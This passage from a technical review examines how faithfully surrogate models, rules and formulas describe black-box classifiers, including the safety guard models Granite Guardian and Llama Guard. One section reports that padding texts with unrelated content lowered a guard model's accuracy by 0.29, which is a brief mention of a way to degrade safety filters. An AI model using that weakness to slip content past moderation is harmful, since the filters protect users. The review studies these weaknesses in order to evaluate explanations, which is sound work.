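Here *t* is FactReasoner's threshold, *N* is the number of rounds of merging and the $c_z$ are the original concepts. With a threshold of 0.9, the factor $t^N$ falls to 0.59 after five rounds and 0.35 after ten. When concepts often occur together, the sum can also push the bound above 1, which is impossible for a probability. If two concepts each appear in 60% of texts, the bound after one round is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The bound concerns only whether labels follow from concepts, so experiments are needed to test whether the rules match the classifier.

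### How well the rules match the classifiers

Gajcin and colleagues measured fidelity on seven datasets, with GELPE as the baseline. The table also gives the share of harmful texts in six of them, calculated from the counts in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). That paper's versions of the datasets may differ slightly from the ones Gajcin and colleagues used.

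| Dataset | Harmful texts | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 100% | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| AgentHarm | – | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 55% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SafeRLHF | 50% | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| XSTest | 44% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
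| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

GloVE's fidelity ranges from 0.71 to 0.98 for Granite Guardian and from 0.57 to 0.97 for Llama Guard. The highest scores are on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes as sets of 239 and 100 harmful prompts. A competent classifier labels nearly all of these prompts harmful, so a surrogate that always answers "harmful" would match it nearly every time.

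AgentHarm seems to have the same problem. When Gajcin and colleagues removed the FactReasoner check, the rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 5% of AgentHarm and none of SimpleSafetyTests, with an F1 score of 0 on both. These rules probably labelled everything harmless. If so, labelling everything harmful would have given agreement of about 95% and 100%, at least as high as GloVE's.

The four mixed datasets are more informative. On them, GloVE's average fidelity is 0.78 for Granite Guardian, compared with 0.63 for GELPE. For Llama Guard, the averages are 0.65 for GloVE and 0.66 for GELPE, so concepts did not improve overall agreement. They did help identify the texts that Llama Guard labels harmful. On BeaverTails, the two methods have the same fidelity, but the F1 score is 0.70 for GloVE and 0.16 for GELPE, which suggests that GELPE's rules rarely predicted "harmful" when Llama Guard did.

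GELPE's score of 0.22 on SimpleSafetyTests is suspiciously low. A tree fitted to outputs that are nearly all "harmful" would normally learn to answer "harmful" every time. The large gap between GELPE and GloVE is probably due more to how the baseline was trained than to the advantages of concepts over words.

Removing the FactReasoner check lowered fidelity for Llama Guard from 0.77 to 0.32 on SafeRLHF and from 0.75 to 0.57 on BeaverTails. For Granite Guardian, fidelity fell by only 0.02 to 0.09 on the mixed datasets. These losses are close to the variation between experiments, since GloVE's scores for the same classifier and dataset differ by up to 0.09 between the main comparison and this test.

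On the OpenAI Moderation data, removing the check raised fidelity for Llama Guard from 0.56 to 0.73 but lowered the F1 score from 0.60 to 0. The rules produced without the check matched none of Llama Guard's "harmful" labels, yet they look better than GloVE's when judged by fidelity alone.

### A weakness missing from the rules

Gajcin and colleagues also altered the texts to test whether the classifiers and the rules stayed accurate. In one test, a language model added unrelated content before and after 100 texts from the OpenAI Moderation data. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 0.29, while the accuracy of the rules rose by 0.04. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 0.26 when the language model expanded the texts and by 0.24 when it replaced words with synonyms. The accuracy of the rules fell by 0.07 in both cases.

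Gajcin and colleagues count this as robustness. That would be an advantage if the rules were going to replace the filter, but a description of Granite Guardian should show that padding a text makes its verdicts much less reliable, and a company that relied on these rules would not learn this.

Fidelity must also be much lower on the padded texts than on the originals. On the full dataset, the accuracies of Granite Guardian and the rules differ by only 0.01. If the same was true of the 100 texts before padding, padding widened the difference to about 0.32. The two must then disagree on at least about 32% of the padded texts, so fidelity is at most about 0.68, compared with 0.83 on the full dataset before padding.

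The rules also did not reproduce an increase in the model's accuracy. Inserting punctuation into the texts raised Granite Guardian's accuracy by 0.19 but lowered the rules' accuracy by 0.02.

The rules probably held up because a language model determines whether a text contains a concept such as "weapon making", and it can still detect the concept when it appears between two irrelevant paragraphs. Some of the surrogate's behaviour therefore comes from the model that applies the rules and isn't visible in the wording of the rules.

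### Who applies the rules

Every program applies a rule such as "debt exceeds 40% of income" in the same way, but programs may differ on what counts as "distressing imagery". Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a related setting in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They had language models write lists of principles summarising records of which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

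The same list of principles can lead to different choices depending on how it is applied. One method is to show a language model the whole list and ask which answer is better. Another is to apply each principle separately and choose the answer that the majority favour. On average, the two methods gave the same choice for only 73% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The list has no rule for resolving conflicts between principles, such as when one favours the shorter answer and another the more complete one.

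Language models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both marked a principle as relevant to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for a model checked against itself. Clifford and colleagues then discarded weak principles and rewrote doubtful ones using examples where those principles had failed, which raised agreement between the two procedures to 78%.

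A fidelity score for written rules therefore measures the rules together with the model that applies them. The score could change if a different model or a person applied the rules. In Gajcin and colleagues' small user study, readers of GloVE's rules predicted the classifier's verdicts correctly only 60% of the time.

### A language model as the author

A language model can also write the surrogate itself by experimenting on the black box. In the stroke study described at the start, Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra to audit 32 models that predict death or disability. The result was a formula that, unlike GloVE's rules, any program can evaluate in the same way.

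Liu and Yang had planted one flaw in each of 24 models and left eight clean. They measured the flaws in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. Lowering the log-odds by 1 turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. There were eight flaws of each kind:

- *An underestimated subgroup.* The model's log-odds were 1.0 too low for patients who met two or three conditions, such as being over a certain age and having an irregular heartbeat.
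- *A reversed risk factor.* Something that should raise the predicted risk lowered it instead.
- *An implausible step.* The log-odds jumped up or down by 1.0 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke.

The language model could invent patients and send code to a tool that returned the models' predictions for them. It had no patient records and couldn't see inside the models. It was told to report problems of these three kinds, but not that any flaws had been planted. It audited each model three times, in separate sessions that typically took 16 minutes. A program then judged the answers by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance.

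#### The formulas

The language model's formulas had an average R² of 0.976, against 0.959 for the analyst's, so they left 2.4% of the variation unexplained instead of 4.1%. Their average error was 0.126 in log-odds, against 0.186 for the analyst's. For a patient with a risk near 50%, these errors are about 3 and 5 percentage points.

This is a good result for the language model, which had only invented patients to work with, while the analyst fitted the formula on thousands of real ones. But the language model's formulas were also about three times as long, and about 25 of their terms were products of two inputs. Liu and Yang did not test an analyst's formula with 128 terms or a language model's formula with 42, so the comparison can't separate the effect of who wrote the formula from the effect of its length. A formula with 128 terms is more useful for a program to test than for a clinician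 to read.

#### The planted flaws

The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 sessions. The three sessions on each model always had the same outcome, so the result is better counted as 23 of 24 flaws found, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The missed flaw was the weakest of the reversed risk factors.

Liu and Yang wrote a script to search for the flaws, and it found all 24, also using only queries. It searched for subgroups with unexpectedly low or high predictions, checked the direction of each established risk factor and looked for large steps. Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw they had planted and gave the script the list of risk factors, whereas the language model had to design its own search and rely on its own medical knowledge.

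The comparison shows that finding these flaws didn't require a language model once someone knew what to look for. A language model could save people the work of writing a script for every new kind of model. It would be more valuable if it could find faults that nobody had thought to search for, but this study did not test that, because the instructions listed the kinds of problem to look for.

#### The other reported problems

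The language model also reported many problems that Liu and Yang had not planted. They checked each report by querying the black-box model again. A reported step or subgroup passed if it shifted the log-odds by at least 0.25 in the stated direction, and a reported reversal passed if it held on average across patients. A report also passed if it matched the planted flaw.

| Kind of report | Checkable reports | Passed | Present but too small | True for some patients | Not found |
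|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Reversed risk factor | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Misjudged subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Of the 1,089 checkable reports, 655 (60%) failed. In most of the failures, the language model had reported a real step that was too small to pass. These steps came from models built from decision trees, whose predictions naturally move in steps. Their median size was 0.15, and one in eight was below 0.05. Liu and Yang drew up the failure categories after seeing the results, and set no minimum size for a step to count as present.

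The 164 reports that could not be found in the model, 15% of the total, are a more serious problem. Only 9% of the reported steps were missing from the model, but 55% of the reported reversals were. At least 21 of the 22 reversals that passed were planted, because the language model found a planted reversal in 21 sessions. At most one of its 92 other checkable claims that a risk factor worked backwards passed the check. A doctor would probably take such a claim more seriously than a small step.

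In 68 of the 69 successful sessions, the language model listed the planted flaw first. On the clean models, however, it reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 sessions, and in 11 of those the first problem listed was not in the model. A user who doesn't know whether a model is flawed therefore can't rely on the order of the reports alone. Each report is specific enough for a program to check with a few more queries, which should happen before anyone acts on it.

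#### What the model has learned about patients

The language model also listed unexpected relationships in the clean models, in case they reflected something new about strokes. Of these 601, 68 (11%) held among the patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A standard regression on the training data produced 101 relationships, of which 28% held. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also passed a test on the training data, the rates were similar, at 33% and 30%. The models had learned noise as well as real medical relationships, so a formula could match them closely and still give doctors little information about patients.

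### Why the queries matter

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) gives a clearer view of where the ability comes from. Liu and Yang trained neural networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, so they knew which relationships the data contained. They planted one unusual relationship in the training data for some networks and none in the data for the others.

GPT-6 Astra, given a tool for running code, recovered the planted relationship in all 39 sessions, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. In 21 sessions on networks without a planted relationship, it reported none at the locations where one had been planted in the other networks. It did equally well whether it could see the weights or only query the network, so a company could allow this kind of audit without handing over its model.

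Without the tool, the language model had to work out the network's behaviour from a printed list of weights. This worked with 353 weights but became unreliable with 3,457. In the failed attempts, it calculated the slopes of the network's output around one typical patient and applied them to everybody. The slopes were correct for that patient, but the resulting formula was a poor global surrogate, with an R² as low as 0.33.

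One network was trained on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. With the tool, GPT-6 Astra found this subgroup and the correct age limit in all six sessions. A script found the subgroup in less than a second but put the age limit at 70. Two other GPT models also put the limit at 70, and a third missed the subgroup.

The language model listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per session even for the networks with nothing planted. These were small irregularities that the networks did contain, and the language model reported their size correctly. Retraining does not always rule out such accidental relationships. Liu and Yang trained three networks on different resamples of the same patients, and all three contained an interaction between two laboratory values that the data-generating process lacked.

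### Testing explanations against exact answers

A program can check a formula or a reported step, but an explanation in ordinary prose is harder to grade. One solution is to test whether the explanation contains enough information to rebuild the original. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes such a test for 587 policies that control who may use resources on Amazon's cloud. A language model explains a policy in words, a fresh session tries to reconstruct the policy from the explanation alone, and a program compares the two policies mathematically. If the explanation omits an exception, the rebuilt policy will usually treat some request differently.

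In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested the facts on which language models' explanations depend when they explain why a program chose a particular action, for instance in a game. A language model might explain that the program moved right because moving left leads to a dead end. This can only be a good explanation if moving left does lead to a dead end.

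Gross and Spieker used seven small problems, including crossing a slippery grid, trading a stock and scheduling jobs. Each was simple enough that a model checker, a program that examines every possible situation, could calculate the exact chance of success after each action. They then asked three language models questions such as which action was best, which of two situations was safer, and whether a group of situations included a dead end. They chose up to 20 cases for each kind of question, favouring those that looked difficult.

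| Answers from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 |

The averages hide large differences between problems. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the old puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, which it may have seen many times in training. On job scheduling it scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 for random guessing. Questions about dead ends and the worst action were the hardest across all models.

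These scores don't measure the quality of the explanations. Gross and Spieker say correct answers are necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. A language model might correctly predict that moving left leads to a dead end and still give the wrong reason for the program's move to the right, if the program would have moved right even without the dead end.

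## How much fidelity a simple summary can have

A surrogate can usually match a black box better if it is allowed to be longer, as the 128-term formulas in the stroke study did. As in the basic recipe, the builder decides when to stop by minimising disagreement plus λ times size. If size is the number of leaves and λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it raises fidelity by at least 1 percentage point. Suppose the best trees for the bank's model have these fidelities:

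| Leaves | Fidelity | Total with λ = 0.02 | Total with λ = 0.01 | Total with λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.202 |
| 4 | 88% | **0.20** | 0.16 | 0.124 |
| 8 | 93% | 0.23 | **0.15** | 0.078 |
| 16 | 95% | 0.37 | 0.21 | **0.066** |

The best tree has 4, 8 or 16 leaves, depending on λ. The right λ depends on how much readers can take in, so it can't be calculated. A builder can publish the fidelity at every tree size and let readers choose.

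In this example a few leaves go a long way. For some models they achieve nothing.

### A function that no short tree can describe

Suppose a model takes *n* yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and 0, and outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. This function is called parity. Suppose also that all 2ⁿ input combinations are equally likely, and that each split in the surrogate tree tests one input.

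If the tree reaches a leaf after fewer than *n* questions, at least one fact is still unknown there, so the inputs in the leaf form pairs that differ only in that fact. Changing one fact switches the number of ones between odd and even, so the model gives the two inputs in each pair different outputs. The leaf gives both the same prediction, which is right for exactly one of them. If every leaf has a depth below *n*, the tree therefore agrees with the model on exactly half of all inputs, no better than a tree with no splits.

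An exact tree has to ask about every fact on every path, so it needs 2ⁿ leaves, or 1,024 for ten facts. If only *m* of the leaves reach full depth, they are right about one input each and the tree is right about half of the rest:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{2^{\,n+1}}$$

For ten facts, a fidelity of 90% takes at least 820 full-depth leaves.

If the model instead outputs 1 exactly when the first two of the ten facts are both true, a tree with three leaves matches it on all 1,024 inputs. The parity example has the same number of inputs, but there the effect of each fact depends on all the others.

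The result for parity also depends on the form of the summary. One sentence can describe the function. Vidal and Ferry point out that decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin, avoid the exponential growth. For ten facts, a diagram needs 19 decision nodes, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even.

Fidelity also depends on the query distribution. If each fact is true for 1% of inputs, independently of the others, an even number of facts are true for about 91% of inputs. A tree that always predicts 0 then has a fidelity of about 91%.

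Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied which functions small trees can approximate in general. They fix the set of questions that splits may ask, and require the approximation to work for any distribution of inputs. If the set of questions is simple enough (formally, if it has a bounded VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility), exactly one of three things is true:

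- For some distributions, no tree can get the error below a certain level.
- Trees can get as close as desired for every distribution, but no limit on their depth holds for all distributions.
- A single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

A model that predicts "high risk" inside a circle and "low risk" outside it can illustrate all three. If splits can test only a point's height, they can't separate a point inside the circle from one outside it at the same height. If splits can use any straight line, a tree can approximate the circle with a polygon, but the polygon needs more sides as the inputs concentrate near the circle's edge. If no inputs fall in a narrow ring just outside the circle, a polygon drawn within that ring separates the classes perfectly, so a fixed number of lines is enough.

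Surprisingly, there is no intermediate case, such as a depth that has to grow slowly as the required accuracy rises. But the fixed depth can still be too large for a reader, as with ten-fact parity, where it is ten. The theorem also doesn't give a method for finding the tree.

### Describing a smaller region

A builder can also keep a summary short by covering only some of the inputs. Suppose a three-leaf tree matches the bank's model on 98% of employed applicants, who make up 70% of the total, and on 60% of self-employed applicants. Its overall fidelity is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.60, or about 87%. The bank could add leaves to raise this figure, or it could publish the same three leaves as a description of employed applicants only, with 98% fidelity and 70% coverage.

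Poyiadzi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage. In a toy example, a tree with seven leaves had a fidelity of 92% over the whole input space. They argue that a smaller tree could reach the same fidelity within a smaller region. A user might fix the region and the tree size and look for the best fidelity, or set a minimum fidelity and see how the tree grows as the region widens.

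The choice of region can change an explanation's content as well as its length. In another toy example, Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted linear surrogates to a neural network inside circles of different sizes around one point. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the widest circle but negative in narrower ones. Readers therefore need to know where an explanation applies, and they can recognise a region like "employed applicants" but not a circle of a certain radius around one applicant.

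Narrowing the region doesn't always make the whole model easier to describe. Fixing eight of the ten facts in the parity example makes a tree with four leaves exact, but that tree covers only one input in 256. Covering every input would take 256 such trees, with 1,024 leaves in total.

### Exact surrogates for forests

In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) developed the method mentioned earlier, which replaces a forest with the smallest single tree that is exactly equivalent to it. It shares its name with the older sampling method but doesn't rely on samples.

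A single tree that reproduces a forest's predictions exactly can be much simpler than the forest. Suppose three trees vote on whether an applicant is high risk. One votes yes if debt exceeds 30% of income, another if it exceeds 40%, and the third if it exceeds 50%. The majority votes yes exactly when debt exceeds 40%, so a tree with one split can replace all three.

For larger forests, the method works as follows:

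1. It lists every threshold that the forest uses for each feature. These thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the forest's output is constant within each box. Three features with nine thresholds each give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 boxes.
2. It considers regions, which are rectangular blocks of neighbouring boxes. If the forest predicts the same class throughout a region, a single leaf describes it.
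3. Otherwise, it looks for the threshold that splits the region into the two parts that are easiest to describe. The depth of the best tree for a region *R* is

$$\Phi(R) = \min_{\text{splits}} \Big( 1 + \max\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\, \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\} \Big)$$

4. It stores the answer for each region, so that it never has to solve the same region twice.

The example with 1,000 boxes has 55³ = 166,375 regions, and each additional feature with nine thresholds multiplies that number by 55. The method can avoid examining them all because a region never needs a deeper tree than a region that contains it. If the left part of a split needs at least as deep a tree as the right part, the program can skip all thresholds further to the right, since they would only enlarge the left part.

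Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, whether size means depth or the number of leaves. Vidal and colleagues still solved the problem for small forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. Minimising depth took 7 seconds on average and minimising leaves took about 4 minutes, although the breast-cancer forests took 23 minutes.

| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Exact tree, smallest depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | After pruning |
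|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 (pulsar signals) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

The figures are leaf counts averaged over ten forests per dataset. For the pulsar data, a tree with 12 leaves reproduces the forest exactly, and a person could read all of them. For the breast-cancer data, even the exact tree with the fewest leaves has about 890, far more than the forest itself. Forests used in practice often have hundreds of deeper trees, so their exact equivalents could be much larger.

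Many of these leaves describe combinations that no record contains, such as a pregnant man. The last column shows the trees of smallest depth after pruning every split that has no training record on one side. The pruned trees still match their forests on all the training records, because pruning removes only branches that no training record reaches. Their average accuracy on new records was 80.3%, against 80.4% for the forests. But they are no longer guaranteed to match their forests on other inputs, and similar accuracy doesn't rule out disagreements about individual people.

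Vidal and colleagues also offer a faster version that keeps the guarantee but doesn't try to find the smallest tree. Its trees had about 20% more leaves than necessary, and it handled a dataset of over 130,000 records and 50 features in less than a minute. Both versions need the forest's thresholds, so a regulator who can only query a vendor's model can't use either.

### Training the black box to fit a tree

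Developers who control the training can approach the problem from the other side and make the black box easier to describe. *Tree regularisation* trains a neural network to minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{average path length}$$

To find the average path length, a program fits a decision tree to the network's outputs and counts the splits each input passes through before reaching a leaf. If half of the patients reach a leaf after one split and the other half after three, the average is 2.

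Networks learn by making small changes to their weights in whichever direction lowers the total. The tree-fitting step gives no such direction, so a second, small network learns to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and training uses these estimates in place of the actual path length.

Requiring a single short tree for all inputs can make the network too simple to predict well. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) instead encourage a short tree in each of several regions that experts define, such as intensive-care patients grouped by how ill they are. Penalising the sum of the trees' path lengths worked badly because training could reduce the sum by oversimplifying one region and leaving another complex. They therefore penalise only the regions with the longest paths.

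On a toy problem with five regions and noisy training labels, an ordinary network had an accuracy of 83.0% and an average path length of 17.9. With a penalty on a single tree, accuracy was 84.5% and path length was 6.3. The regional method reached 93.1% with a path length of 8.2. The data suited the regional method because the true pattern differed between the regions.

On six real datasets, including records of intensive-care and HIV patients, the fidelity of the trees averaged 89% and ranged from 87.6% to 91.0%. Wu and colleagues want the network to depart from the tree on difficult cases, because at 100% fidelity it would do nothing that the tree couldn't. A stronger penalty brings fidelity closer to 100% but lowers accuracy.

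So even after training designed to make the network resemble short trees, the two disagree about one input in nine, and the trees don't show which ones. The trees were still useful to doctors. An intensive-care specialist confirmed that mental status was a key factor in predicting who was on a ventilator. An HIV specialist preferred a tree from the regularised network to one trained directly on the same patients, because its splits captured more about the genetics of the virus. But the method can't explain a model a hospital has already bought, because it produces a different model.

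### Letting rules make some of the decisions

A hybrid model lets simple rules decide the cases they cover and sends the rest to a black box. The rules explain their own decisions exactly, because they produced them. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) defines the *transparency* of such a system as the share of inputs that the rules handle, which is a kind of coverage. The rules aren't surrogates, though, because they are built to predict the true outcome and may override the black box's prediction.

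In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) choose rules by weighing the whole system's accuracy, the number of conditions and the transparency. On a survey about juvenile delinquency, two rules with seven conditions in total handled 80% of cases. The hybrid's accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 90.4% for the black box alone. On census data, two rules handled 71.6% of people, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 85.0%.

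Both census rules predict a low income, so the black box still makes every high-income prediction. Similarly, a bank's rules could approve the easy applications and leave every rejection to the black box. Transparency would be high, but the applicants most likely to ask for a reason would not get one.

The method in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) lets the user set a minimum transparency, then searches exhaustively for the best list of rules that meets it. On two census datasets, rules could handle about 70% of people without any loss of accuracy, with all three kinds of black box tested. On the COMPAS data, three rules about age and earlier offences handled 43% of defendants, and the hybrid predicted reoffending better than the random forest alone. Ferry and colleagues suggest that the simple part limits overfitting, where a complex model learns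 accidents of its training data. Some tasks show no such benefit. When Wang and Lin predicted whether drivers would accept a coupon, accuracy fell steadily as the rules handled more cases.

### Rudin's argument against surrogates

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should not rely on surrogates for important decisions at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which appeared in a journal in 2019, presents a dilemma:

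- If the surrogate is imperfect, it is wrong somewhere. A surrogate with 90% fidelity misdescribes the model one time in ten. Someone who can't tell when this happens can't trust the explanation, and so has no reason to trust the black box either.
- If the surrogate is perfect, nobody needs the black box. The organisation can use the surrogate to make the decisions.

Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start, arguing that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on data with meaningful columns. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences is about as accurate on data from a Florida county. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped more, because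 it exposed errors in the data.

The claim about perfect surrogates is right if the surrogate is short. A company with the pulsar forest could replace it with the 12-leaf tree and lose nothing. But the exact tree for the breast-cancer forest has about 890 leaves, so a perfect copy isn't always readable. The pruned trees give Rudin better support. They are much shorter and almost as accurate as the forests, so there is little reason to keep the forests, even though the trees don't copy them exactly.

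Rudin's claim about imperfect surrogates is strongest when someone uses the surrogate to justify a particular decision. If the surrogate is a tree with 90% fidelity, an applicant may get a reason that doesn't match the model's decision. The main replies to Rudin concern other uses, which can tolerate errors better.

### Replies to Rudin

*Some people have to examine a model that they can't replace.* A regulator, a court or a hospital buying software may be able to query a model but not redesign it. Rudin suggests a law that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would make companies report how accurate readable alternatives are. Either might reduce the number of black boxes, but people still have to examine the ones in use today. That gives outsiders a good reason to build a surrogate, but it doesn't give vendors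 a good reason to sell a black box or to offer a surrogate in its defence.

*A surrogate can reveal faults before anyone uses the model.* The tree for the diabetes forest did this, and it didn't need perfect fidelity because the researchers checked the suspicious branch against the forest and the patient records. Rudin accepts a version of this point. A neural network for reading X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable", which appeared on images from a certain type of machine, and Rudin writes that even an explained black box would have exposed the problem. However, a surrogate is much better at revealing a fault than at ruling one out. If it matches the model on 90% of inputs and looks sensible, a serious fault could still lie in the other 10%.

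*Simple models are sometimes less accurate.* Wang and Lin compared three black boxes with several kinds of readable model, which they limited to fewer than 30 rules or leaves. The table gives the best accuracy of each type. A linear model reached 90.9% on the delinquency survey, but the table omits it because it had 303 coefficients.

| Task | Best black box | Best readable model | Difference (points) | Highest possible fidelity |
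|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (census) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 1.2 | 98.8% |
| Juvenile delinquency | 90.4% | 88.6% | 1.8 | 98.2% |
| Accepting a coupon | 77.4% | 67.8% | 9.6 | 90.4% |
| Police frisking | 70.2% | 67.9% | 2.3 | 97.7% |

The differences are small except on the coupon data, which doesn't involve high-stakes decisions. Rudin would also object that the comparison uses fixed data, whereas analysts with a readable model can often improve the data and try again. Still, Vidal and Ferry conclude that single decision trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks, and that those tasks need explanations produced after training. Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tables with meaningful columns. It is weaker for images, where Rudin claims only that some forms of readability are possible without losing accuracy.

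The accuracy lost by replacing a black box with a short model can justify keeping the black box, but it also limits how closely a short surrogate can match it. When two models agree on an input, they are either both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy must come from inputs on which they disagree. If no readable model can predict more than 67.8% of the coupon decisions correctly, none can agree with the best black box, which is 9.6 points more accurate, on more than 100 − 9.6 = 90.4% of them. The last column of the table gives this limit for each task. The true limits may be somewhat higher, since a better search might find more accurate readable models, but actual surrogates may agree with the black box much less often than the limits allow.

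## What an average fidelity score hides

If the bank's model refuses 950 of 1,000 applicants, a surrogate that refuses everyone has a fidelity of 95%. Like the empty decision set described earlier, it doesn't show which 50 applicants the model approves or why.

### Base rates and kappa

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the agreement between two models with the agreement expected by chance:

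$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, which is the fidelity, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, if each model gave its answers at its usual rates but independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Unlike the surrogate that always refuses, a short tree might approve 30 of the 50 applicants whom the model approves, along with 20 whom the model refuses. The tree and the model would then each refuse 95% of applicants, so their chance agreement would be 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

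| Surrogate | Fidelity | Fidelity on the model's approvals | Fidelity on the model's refusals | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 95% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 0 |
| Short tree | 96% | 60% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 0.58 |

The tree is far more informative, but its fidelity is only one point higher. The two middle columns give the *per-class fidelity*, which shows where the errors are. The tree misses 40% of the approvals, which kappa alone would not show.

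Higher agreement can even come with a lower kappa. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. They agreed on 80.8% of cases of one type, with a kappa of 0.42. On another type they agreed on 82.3%, but kappa was only 0.35 because the agreement expected by chance was higher, at about 73% compared with 67% for the first type.

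For numerical outputs, R² already gives a constant surrogate a score of 0, but a related problem remains if the outputs fall into two clusters. Chlenski and colleagues compared how strongly two language models, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, tended towards "true" or "false" on a set of questions. The squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 when they split the questions by correct answer. Much of the overall correlation came from both models tending towards the correct answer. Similarly, a surrogate that only separates the bank's very safe applicants from its very risky ones could have a high R² and still rank applicants poorly within each group.

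### Groups within the average

Overall fidelity is the average of each group's fidelity, weighted by group size. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.97 for 900 applicants and 0.70 for the other 100 has an overall fidelity of 0.943.

The surrogate's fidelity for the smaller group could be as low as 43% with the same overall fidelity, if it matched the model on all 900 applicants in the larger group.

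Burger shows that the same arithmetic applies to any division of the inputs into regions. In one experiment, Burger fitted a local surrogate, a simple model, around each of 50 points where a neural network was almost undecided between two classes. Target-Model Skill, which measures improvement over a constant prediction, averaged 0.742 over the whole neighbourhoods but 0.258 close to the points the surrogates were supposed to explain. Few of the test inputs were that close, so errors there hardly affected the score for the whole neighbourhood.

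Global surrogates have the same weakness. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts Californian house prices. The surrogate's fidelity score was about 0.65 on ordinary test data but 0.289 in the lowest-income areas, where the network's behaviour was far from linear. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found a similar drop in a language model that imitates people answering a survey. Agreement with the real answers was 0.85 overall and 0.40 among conservatives, although the size of the drop is somewhat uncertain because the subgroup was small.

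Fidelity estimates for small groups are imprecise. With 100 applicants, a measured fidelity of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 79%. With 20 applicants, the interval is about twice as wide.

### Measuring the fidelity gap

Balagopalan and colleagues studied whether explanations describe a model equally well for people of different sexes and races. They proposed two measures of the *fidelity gap*. If *F* is the overall fidelity and $F_j$ is the fidelity for group *j*, the first measure is how far the worst-described group falls below the average:

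$$\Delta = \max_j \,(F - F_j)$$

The second is the average difference $|F_j - F_k|$ over all pairs of groups. In the example above, the first gap is 0.943 − 0.70 = 0.243 and the second is 0.27.

They trained two black boxes, a logistic regression and a neural network, on each of four datasets. They explained each black box with two local methods, LIME and SHAP, and two global surrogates, a small decision tree and an additive formula with a separate curve for each numerical feature. None of the models used the person's sex or race as an input. The table gives the gaps for the neural networks, in percentage points.

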